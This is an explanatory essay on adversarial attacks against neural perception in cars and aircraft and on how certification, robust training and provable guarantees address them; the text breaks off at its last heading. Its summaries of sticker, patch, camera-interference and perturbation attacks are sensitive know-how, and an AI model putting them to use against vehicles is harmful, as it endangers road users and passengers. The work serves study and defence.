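# Certifying neural perception in cars and aircraft against adversarial inputs

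## Neural perception, adversarial inputs and what certification attests

A perception component turns a car's or aircraft's sensor data into statements about its surroundings, such as that a stop sign is ahead or that the runway is two kilometres in front and slightly to the left. In many recent cars and some experimental aircraft, this component is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values that engineers set by training it on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. These networks work well on ordinary images but can fail on images that someone has altered to cause errors, and the methods that reduce this weakness tend to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Because cars and aircraft need some form of certification before they reach the public, regulators as well as engineers have to decide how to handle this tradeoff.

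### Two perception networks

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from a car's forward-facing camera is stored as a list of 150,528 brightness values. The network takes this list and returns a box around each object of interest, a class for the object ("stop sign") and a score. Planning software uses that output to start braking. In a car that only assists its driver, the same output may only light a symbol on the dashboard, which the driver can act on or ignore. The harm from a missed sign therefore depends on the rest of the system as much as on the network.

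An aircraft on approach needs a more exact answer. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) divides a vision-based landing system into three stages. The first finds the runway in the image, the second extracts features such as its corners, and the third estimates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway (its pose). An error in the first stage carries through to the other two. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built the later stages in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network returns the pixel position of each runway corner with a standard deviation, a measure of how far off that position may be. A conventional program uses the corners' true ground coordinates to search for the pose from which they would appear where the network placed them,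 giving less weight to the uncertain ones. The pilot or the autopilot can then use the pose. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes studies that feed it into guidance and control in simulation.

Valentin and colleagues also added a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks the network's inputs or outputs in operation and can reject them. It uses the estimated pose to project the known corners back into the image and rejects the result if they match the network's predictions too poorly. The researchers wanted this check because a network can be confident but badly wrong on an unfamiliar image. They adapted it from satellite navigation, which distinguishes integrity from availability. Integrity is the trust that an output lies within its stated error bound or that the user gets a warning in time. Availability is the share of time in which a function delivers its required performance. A monitor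 that rejects more outputs may protect integrity, but it leaves the pilot without the function more often.

### Adversarial inputs

Write x for an image, f(x) for the network's output on it, and d for a change to the image. The altered image x + d is an adversarial input if

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the largest size allowed. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single brightness value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, set e at 8/255 on this measure, so no value moves by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, a change that people often cannot notice. If the original output was correct, the new one is wrong. The runway network outputs positions, not classes, and almost any change to the image shifts its output a little, so the condition must require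 the output to move by more than a stated tolerance.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the use of adversarial inputs an evasion attack. The term suggests an attacker. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) keep it for brevity in *Lipschitz Thinking* but note that nothing in their mathematics requires intent. A scratch on a lens could in principle satisfy the same condition as a saboteur's sticker. Certification rules, however, often treat accident and sabotage separately.

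Any claim that a system resists these inputs needs a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are very strong, and evaluators use them mainly to test a system against a worst-case adversary.

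What the attacker may change differs just as much:

- A digital perturbation alters the brightness values themselves, usually all of them and each by very little. The attacker needs access to the data somewhere between the camera and the network.
- A printed patch or sticker alters the scene. It may look as conspicuous as the attacker likes, so the natural limit is its area and not the size of the change at each pixel. The pattern also has to survive what NIST lists as real-world distortions: changes of distance, angle and lighting, and the limits of the camera.
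- Interference with a sensor acts on the measurement, for instance by shining a strong light into a camera or firing laser pulses at a lidar, the instrument that measures distance by timing reflected light. Here the physics of the sensor sets the limit, and a bound on pixel values describes it poorly.

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and lidar perception among the tasks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A guarantee against one kind of change to the input does not cover other kinds. For example, a network proven to keep the same output under any faint digital perturbation may still fail when someone tapes a bright square to the sign.

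### Three accuracy scores for one network

Nominal accuracy, which many papers call clean or standard accuracy, is the share of unattacked test inputs on which the output is correct. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the output stays correct under the strongest attacks tried within a stated threat model. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a proof shows that the output is correct for every perturbation the threat model allows. Some methods replace the proof with a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence.

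Suppose that an engineer tests a sign-reading network on ten images of stop signs.

| Images | Output on the unaltered image | Strongest attack tried | Search for a proof of stability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | correct | fails | succeeds | nominal, robust, certified |
| 5 and 6 | correct | fails | no answer | nominal, robust |
| 7 to 9 | correct | succeeds | cannot succeed | nominal only |
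| 10 | wrong ("speed limit") | not needed | succeeds | none |

The same network has a nominal accuracy of 90%, a robust accuracy of 60% and a certified accuracy of 40%. The last two figures differ because no attack has worked on images 5 and 6, but no proof rules one out. The share of images on which the network withstands every allowed perturbation is therefore between 40% and 60%. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on this share, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a stronger attack could later lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because a better method of proof could raise it. Either figure could change without any change to the network. Computing the true share would require checking every perturbation of each image, which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains is in general computationally intractable.

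Image 10 is included because the word "certified" misleads people. The proof succeeded, but it shows that the network will call this stop sign a speed limit sign under every allowed perturbation. Brau and colleagues state explicitly that such a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Correctness counts toward the score only because someone labelled the test images beforehand, and the images a car sees on the road have no labels.

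The scores also apply only to the threat model they were computed for. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on defences against patches, counts an image towards certified accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and provably gives the same label to its patched versions. A certified accuracy of 40% against patches measures something different from 40% against faint digital noise, and neither figure means much without the size of patch or noise it covers.

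### Why a high average says little about the worst case

Nominal accuracy estimates how often, on average, the network errs on images drawn in the same way as the test images. Ideally these come from across its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of weather, place, speed and so on in which the system is designed to work. This is a sensible measure for failures that occur by chance, but it covers very few of the slightly altered versions of each image. The small pictures that Salvatore and colleagues used have 3,072 brightness values. If each value may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, a single picture has as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed variants, a number with about 3,780 digits, and the ordinary test covers only one of them.

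Sampling more variants at random would not help much, as a simplified calculation shows. If the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of n brightness values, with weights of equal magnitude w but varying sign, random noise of size e typically shifts the score by about e·w·√n, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that they all shift the score the same way, by e·w·n in total. That is √n times as large, or about 388 times for an image of 150,528 values. Real networks are not linear, but the standard attacks treat them as roughly linear close to a given image. In the procedure Yan and Yin describe, the attacker computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this while staying within the limit. According to Brau and colleagues,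 such perturbations take little computation to find and, unless they are large, rarely occur by chance.

A network can classify ordinary images accurately and still have no robustness to adversarial ones. One network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. The images were tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, not road scenes, and the attack was digital, so the result does not show that a car's camera system would fail as completely. More ordinary testing, over any number of kilometres, would not have revealed the network's lack of robustness.

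### What authorities and makers attest

People use "certified" for several quite different acts in transport, and none of them is the mathematical proof just described.

For aircraft, an authority determines whether the design complies. US rules, as published in the eCFR, the online federal code, require an applicant for a type certificate to show compliance with all applicable requirements and to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how it did so. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the requirements and that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. If the rules lack adequate standards for a novel feature, the FAA prescribes special conditions. In the European Union, the aviation safety agency, EASA, makes this determination. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the agency first settles which requirements apply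 and accepts a programme for meeting them, and the applicant then demonstrates compliance through analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. According to the Croatian aviation authority's *Type Certificate, Supplemetal Type Certificate, Repair design*, the certificate covers the aircraft type with all its built-in parts. It therefore covers a perception network on board. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that safety-related events may occur even in products that comply fully, partly because the requirements may not address every risk. European applicants therefore declare only that they have identified no unsafe feature.

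Cars in Europe need type approval. Under the EU's framework law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, attesting that the car matches the approved type. Great Britain has kept the procedure in its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, where the authority may also grant approval only after verification. According to the German car industry association VDA, the older European procedure consisted mainly of testing prototypes before approval, but member states must now also regularly spot-check vehicles already approved for the market.

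In the United States, no authority approves a car model before sale. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet them. NHTSA periodically tests a selection of vehicles, and manufacturers must also keep their products free of safety-related defects. The trade association SEMA tells makers of vehicle parts that they need a reasonable basis for certifying, such as engineering analysis, physical tests or computer simulation. Self-certification therefore attests to the maker's own judgement of compliance, which can be challenged later. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that some states, including California, Texas and Pennsylvania, add their own permits for driverless operation.

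A law binds everyone within its scope. A standard is usually a technical document from a body such as the engineering society SAE, and following it is voluntary unless a law or an authority makes it compulsory. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, despite their title, are law. Companies face pressure to follow even voluntary standards. EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance alongside its binding rules, and asks applicants to name the industry standards they will follow and identify any departure from the published means. In the United States, SEMA warns that a maker who disregards an industry standard risks liability claims and a finding by NHTSA that the product is unsafe.

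### The exchange in question

NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as "inherent". The theoretical case for this is a theorem that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states informally. The theorem shows that for some kinds of data, a classifier can reach high nominal accuracy by combining many cues that are each only weakly related to the right answer, while every robust classifier has to ignore those cues and therefore has lower nominal accuracy. Only experiments can show whether images of road signs and runways are like that, and how much accuracy would be lost.

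Suppose engineers can make a stop-sign detector harder to deceive only by making it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a regulator must decide whether to accept the exchange. Network A has a nominal accuracy of 99% and a certified accuracy of zero; network B has 95% and 60%. Under a rule that sets only a minimum for ordinary performance, which is how the U.S. Department of Transportation describes the federal car standards, B's guarantee doesn't count. Both networks pass if the minimum is 94%, but B fails if it is 97%, however strong its proof. US aviation law leaves a little more room, because the FAA may accept a design that misses a requirement if other factors compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety. But it is far from obvious that a proof about small changes to pixels would count as such a factor, or that it should, when B misses more signs under ordinary conditions.

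## What attacks have done to perception systems

For a regulator, the value of a guarantee against adversarial inputs depends partly on how much harm such inputs can do on a road or runway. The evidence on this harm is much better for cars than for aircraft, and it is best for attacks on traffic signs, which stand unguarded beside public roads.

### Printed signs and production cars

By 2018 academic groups had printed stop signs that fooled research networks, though some researchers in the late 2010s doubted that a printed adversarial pattern could survive real viewing conditions. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested a production car. They computed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, showed them to a second network on a television screen, and kept about 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of the usable viewing positions.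 They removed some of these by hand, printed the rest at full size, and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers also counted freezing the sign-reading system for about a minute as a success. The 40% applies only to one car and to signs that had passed two rounds of selection.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test of production cars so far, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. Two of the models read stop signs and three read speed-limit signs, giving five pairs of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three published attacks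 that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. Because they could not see inside the cars' software, they designed a version of each attack on each of two publicly available networks, then tested whether it worked on the cars. They drove each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to unfamiliar networks. The attacks' ranking in those papers did not hold on the cars either. The two successes came from attacks with reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, and the attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

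The two averages are not quite comparable, because the earlier papers mostly counted single video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the 6.67% counts whole approaches to a sign. The researchers also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about one case in sixteen. They estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that share includes every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test. The study does establish that a published success rate is a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a particular car, and can be either too high or too low.

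### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a partial explanation in how production cars store signs. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood. The researchers call this behaviour spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

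It makes a sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Someone who wants to hide a stop sign has to deceive the car at every moment of the approach, because a single correct detection goes into memory. Someone who wants the car to see a stop sign that is not there has to succeed only once. The study puts this into a formula. Let d be the distance over which the car can read the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to store a detection. The car then has m = d/(v·t) separate chances to store one. If the attack succeeds in each of them with probability x, then

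chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting 97%. The full version of the formula lets x vary with distance. The researchers applied the formula to two attacks from a 2019 paper, using measurements on six research networks that the attacks had not been designed for. The formula gave success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for planting, although the frame-by-frame rates had made hiding look stronger.

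Memory cannot explain the whole gap between laboratory and car, because the only model without it resisted every attack, and the stickers fooled only one model, which had memory. The formula x^m also treats the successive chances as independent, which is doubtful when the same sticker is in view in the same light. If a sticker works either consistently or not at all on a given network, hiding is easier than the formula implies.

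An attack's success also depends on the car's speed. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. A car that can read a sign from 45 metres and needs one second to store it has about 20 chances to do so at 5 mph, but only three or four at 30 mph. By the study's formula, a sticker that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 12% of approaches at 5 mph and 70% at 30 mph. For cars that remember signs, the 6.67% may therefore understate the risk on ordinary roads.

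In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make false signs, pictures that people take for logos or street art but that sign recognition systems classify as a particular traffic sign. The pictures succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles and lighting, and in 97% of tests against the sign recognition systems of two production cars. The cars and the attack differ from those in the earlier study, so comparing this result with the 6.67% there does not isolate the effect of memory, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts. A hidden stop sign can send a car into a junction, whereas a false one can make an automated car brake hard in fast traffic. In a driving simulator, the attack caused an unnecessary emergency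 stop every time.

### From missed detections to missed stops

In a self-driving car, a detector's output passes through other software before it affects the brakes. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, a planner decides where to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. In an earlier study from the same group, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an attack's effect remains after these steps. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and deleted detections to match those rates.

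The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but none of the attacks made the simulated car overrun the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The stickers worked best when the car was far from the stop sign and worst around the distance at which it had to start braking. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

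The 71.2% figure is misleading because it averages over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres that detector, an older one called YOLOv2, did not find an unaltered stop sign either. The same calculation on the paper's measurements for the unaltered sign gives a miss rate of about 66%, so the sticker added roughly five percentage points.

The rest of the system cannot be relied on to protect the car. The same researchers redesigned two of the attacks to focus on the distances that determine whether the car stops. The results below come from ten simulated runs at each speed.

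| Detector | Frames missed at all distances, before and after redesign | Frames missed at the deciding distances, before and after | Runs over the stop line, before | Runs over the stop line, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2%, 87.8% | 33.1%, 84.6% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 33.8%, 65.6% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 26.6%, 57.4% | 0% | 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

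The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a lower overall success rate than the original attack on YOLOv2, but at 35 mph it made the car cross the line in every run. At 25 mph it failed until the researchers modified it further, and then it succeeded in one run out of ten. The zeros in the table also depended on the driving system's settings. When the researchers varied the tracker's waiting time and the braking strength, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 98%.

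The reassuring result did not extend to people. When the pedestrian wore a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs even before any redesign, and in about 82% afterwards.

### Complete driving systems, cameras and lidar

In many newer driving systems, a single end-to-end network turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands, so there is no separate detector to attack. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, found a single faint perturbation for each driving video that shifted such networks' steering by an average of 3.54° to 29°, depending on the network, and their speed by 11 to 22 km/h. The attacker knew everything about the network. Because the video was recorded, a steering error could neither build up over time nor prompt a correction, so the result is evidence about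 a component rather than a whole driving system.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested driving systems in CARLA, a simulator where each action changes what the cameras see next. They reproduced the effects of two kinds of camera interference: sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic signals that leave coloured stripes across it. A third attack digitally inserted ghost objects. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences. Continuous blur cut one system's score from 100 to 0.13 and another's from 74 to 1.5, even though the attacks did not affect the lidar or the other sensors. Blurring only every eleventh frame, which meant a blurred frame a little under twice a second, still reduced the first system's score to 36.

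The stripes had erratic effects. When they appeared in every frame at high severity, the first system hardly left the starting point, but when the same stripes appeared in every fourth frame, it got a perfect score. The second system sometimes scored higher under attack, because without the stripes it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The study used a single route of 1,130 metres, so the large drops in score are more informative than the differences between settings.

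Patches had a smaller but more specific effect in *Off the Rails* (2026), which tested end-to-end planners on the NAVSIM benchmark. With a patch in view, one planner chose paths with an unsafe time to collision 22.8% of the time, up from 4.9%. In a driving log that the paper examines in detail, the patch mainly caused frontal collisions, and the planners never left the road or entered the wrong lane.

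Most physical tests of whole vehicles are small in scale. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small robot cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. False lane markings from a projector caused large steering deviations without adding to the load on the car's computer, whereas an attack that recomputed its perturbation during the drive also slowed the car's processing. The projector attack needs no access to the car's software, but most of the others assume an intruder who already has that access and could simply overwrite the steering command.

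Well-timed light pulses can register as echoes in a lidar and create points where there is no object, and strong interference can mask real echoes. Wang, Xie and colleagues cite several demonstrations of spoofing or jamming against cameras, lidar and radar, but only as evidence that the sensors are vulnerable. As with signs, whether a false cluster of points makes a car brake depends on all the later stages of the driving system.

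### Aircraft

The clearest attack on aircraft vision was on a taxiing aircraft, entirely in simulation. Several research groups have worked with TaxiNet, a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading. In *GUARDIAN* (2026), such a network controls a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, using images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Small perturbations of those images steered the aircraft across the runway boundary, 10 metres from the centreline. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The perturbations were digital, so the result does not show that paint or a poster beside the runway could have the same effect.

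An ordinary runway marking can be as harmful to a neural network as a pattern placed by an attacker. In a simulation described in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a network taxiing an aircraft steered it off the runway from a particular starting position. When the researchers covered a marking on the runway, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same position. A 2020 study had tested a tyre mark and found its effect negligible. It is hard to tell by looking at a runway which features will disturb the network.

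There is less evidence about attacks on landing systems. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks among the significant challenges for runway detectors, and proposes training against them. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) searched a flight simulator for conditions in which a camera-guided light aircraft would violate its landing specifications, but did not include an attacker. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) examines an Airbus network that distinguishes aircraft, vehicles and people on the runway, using real video from a project that recorded 400 flights. The images are realistic, but the tests cover only one component, on single images.

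The evidence is thinnest on detecting other aircraft in flight. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) studies a camera-based collision avoidance system in simulation, again without an attacker. Hiding an aircraft from the camera would be serious because the system interrogates the other aircraft for the rest of its position and velocity only after the camera has found it.

None of these studies, on cars or aircraft, documents a malicious attack on a vehicle in service. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the studies are experiments, not surveys of accidents. An attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Unless someone had kept the camera images and examined the sign, investigators would have little evidence to tell whether a sticker or glare made a car run a stop sign.

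### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The rate at which attacks fool a detector is poor evidence for a safety case because it can overstate or understate the danger. The stop-sign attacks of 2023 suppressed many detections but caused no violations, while blur in fewer than one frame in ten made a simulated drive fail. Evidence has to start from the hazard, so a test for missed stop signs should check whether the system still registers the sign at the last point where it can brake in time. *RACF* (2026) applies this kind of test in physical trials with a stop-sign patch. The car passes only if it brakes and stops at a safe distance, and late braking counts as failure.

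If a manufacturer's safety case reports that the published attacks caused no violations in its complete system, that result should not persuade an assessor. Earlier attacks that had caused no violations were not designed to target the whole system, and they did cause violations once researchers redesigned them in 2023 to do so. The attacks in the safety case therefore need to account for the tracker, the planner and the brakes, as a determined attacker would.

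Much of this testing has to take place in simulators, which introduce their own errors. *ALLUDE* (2026) criticises the common practice of pasting a patch onto images after the simulator has rendered them. The pasted patch does not respond to the scene's lighting, and an error of a few pixels in its position can drastically change its appearance from one frame to the next. An attack may therefore fail in the simulator because of rendering flaws that would not protect a real car. Simulated drives also vary without any attack, so *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation already present in an undisturbed drive and counts an attack as successful only if the excess persists over consecutive steps.

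The memory in production cars also affects how much a proof about the network can help. When an attacker hides a real sign, one provably correct detection may be enough, provided that it comes before the braking point and the car stores it. Even a network with a certified accuracy of 40% could therefore offer protection. The same memory helps an attacker who displays a false sign, so the proof would have to hold at every moment and for every billboard, van and T-shirt that the camera sees. Certified accuracy on a test set of stop signs does not cover those objects.

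## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

An ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness to small digital perturbations, so engineers have to build robustness in. They can train the network on attacked images, train it so that its robustness can be proved, or average its outputs over random noise. All of these methods tend to lower ordinary accuracy, and researchers disagree about how much of the loss is avoidable.

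### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the network's internal values, written θ, to reduce a loss L, a number that grows as the output for an image x departs from its label y. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst allowed version of each image instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this aim as a minimum over a maximum:

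min over θ of the average over all images of [ max over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y) ].

S is the set of changes d that the threat model allows. The maximum stands for an attacker looking for the most harmful change, and the minimum for an engineer looking for the network that suffers least from it. In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. Shift each image in a small batch to a random starting point within the limit.
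2. Attack each image with the repeated small changes described earlier, for example in ten steps, to raise the loss as far as possible within the limit.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed.

The search in step 2 may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that it ended at much the same loss every time. They conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports an exception, in which a search of 200 steps from ten starting points failed to fool a network shown a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search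 found a change that made the network read it as a two. Adversarial training can therefore raise robust accuracy, but it doesn't prove that a network is robust.

Robust training also needs larger networks and far more computing. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that it typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. The loss of nominal accuracy depends on the strength of the attacker the engineers prepare for. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The robust accuracies below are for attacks of the size used in training, except for the ordinary network, which was tested against attacks of 8/255.

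| Largest change per brightness value in training | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Both scores have risen considerably since 2018, but the table still shows why the choice of threat model matters. If an authority had required resistance to changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255, nominal accuracy with this method would have been ten points lower. At 8/255, mixing ordinary images into every batch raised nominal accuracy by about five points but lowered robust accuracy by about four. Adversarial training improved nominal accuracy only when training images were scarce, because the altered images then served as extra data. The improvement was clearest on handwritten digits.

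### TRADES and the weight between two errors

Adversarial training leaves the balance between the two kinds of accuracy implicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues made it explicit by splitting the robust error in two:

robust error = nominal error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify. In the earlier example of ten stop signs, the network misread one sign without an attack, and attacks changed its output on three more, so the known robust error was 10% + 30% = 40%.

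Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over d in S of L(f(x), f(x + d)) ].

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the output on an image and the output on its altered version, whether or not either is correct. That term doesn't use the label, so unlabelled images can help with this part of training. The engineer chooses the weight β (1/λ in the paper) according to how much accuracy on ordinary images they are prepared to give up.

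On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised the training weight β from 0.1 to 1 and lost 4.3 points of nominal accuracy while gaining 18.2 points of robust accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered nominal accuracy by another 5.3 points and added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy. Each point of robust accuracy gained therefore came with a much larger loss of nominal accuracy as the network became more robust. On handwritten digits, an easier task, nominal accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range. A manufacturer could measure the same tradeoff for its own sign reader by training it at several weights, and an assessor could ask to see the results.

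### Training for a proof

Interval bound propagation follows the whole set of allowed images through the network at once. Each brightness value starts as an interval from x − e to x + e, with a centre m and a half-width r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds a constant b turns these into

new centre = W·m + b
new half-width = |W|·r,

where |W| is the same table without its minus signs. The simple functions between such layers never decrease, so it is enough to apply them to both ends of each interval. The last layer gives an interval for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the output.

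This calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but its bounds can be very loose because it ignores how values depend on one another. Suppose an input a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and an input b between 0.3 and 0.5. One layer computes a − b, which lies between 0 and 0.4, and a + b, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next layer adds these two, interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.8 to 1.6. The sum is 2a, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4, so the calculated range is twice as wide as the true one. After many layers the intervals may be too wide to prove anything.

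Gowal and colleagues solved much of this problem by training the network to suit the bounds. Their loss is

κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores),

where the worst case takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for all others. Training starts with κ = 1 and e = 0, which is ordinary training, and then slowly lowers κ to one half while raising e to its target. The gradual start matters for nominal accuracy as well as for stability. In 2018 this gave a certified accuracy of 32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which the researchers checked with a slower and more exact method of proof. On shrunken pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it gave about 6% at 1/255.

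Another approach limits how fast the output can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. If the sign of a single score f(x) decides between two classes, an attacker must change the input by at least |f(x)|/K to alter the answer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with K = 1 from parts that do not stretch distances, such as rotations of the data. Certifying an answer from these networks takes almost no extra computation at run time, but the restriction rules out many functions that an ordinary network could compute.

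These certificates measure a change by its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all brightness values. Such limits look larger than they are. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, a Euclidean limit of 36/255 lets an attacker change one value by 36 steps or every value by about two-thirds of a step. The common per-value limit of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps to every value.

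### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) studies randomized smoothing, which requires no special network structure. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, runs the network on each copy, and outputs the most common class. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the classifications cannot change.

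Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. As Yan and Yin set out, the output stays the same for every change with a Euclidean size below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. These two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The system estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

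Raising the noise level σ increases the radius R for a given split of votes, but it also makes the sign harder to read. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network reads "stop sign" on 90% of the noisy copies and "speed limit" on the other 10%. Ignoring sampling error, R is 0.32. Doubling σ would double R if the votes stayed the same, but if the extra noise changes the split to 70% against 30%, R shrinks to 0.26. With still more noise, the network may misread the unaltered sign, which lowers nominal accuracy. A vehicle would also have to run the network many times on every frame, which limits the method when there is little time for a decision.

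### An argument that the loss is unavoidable

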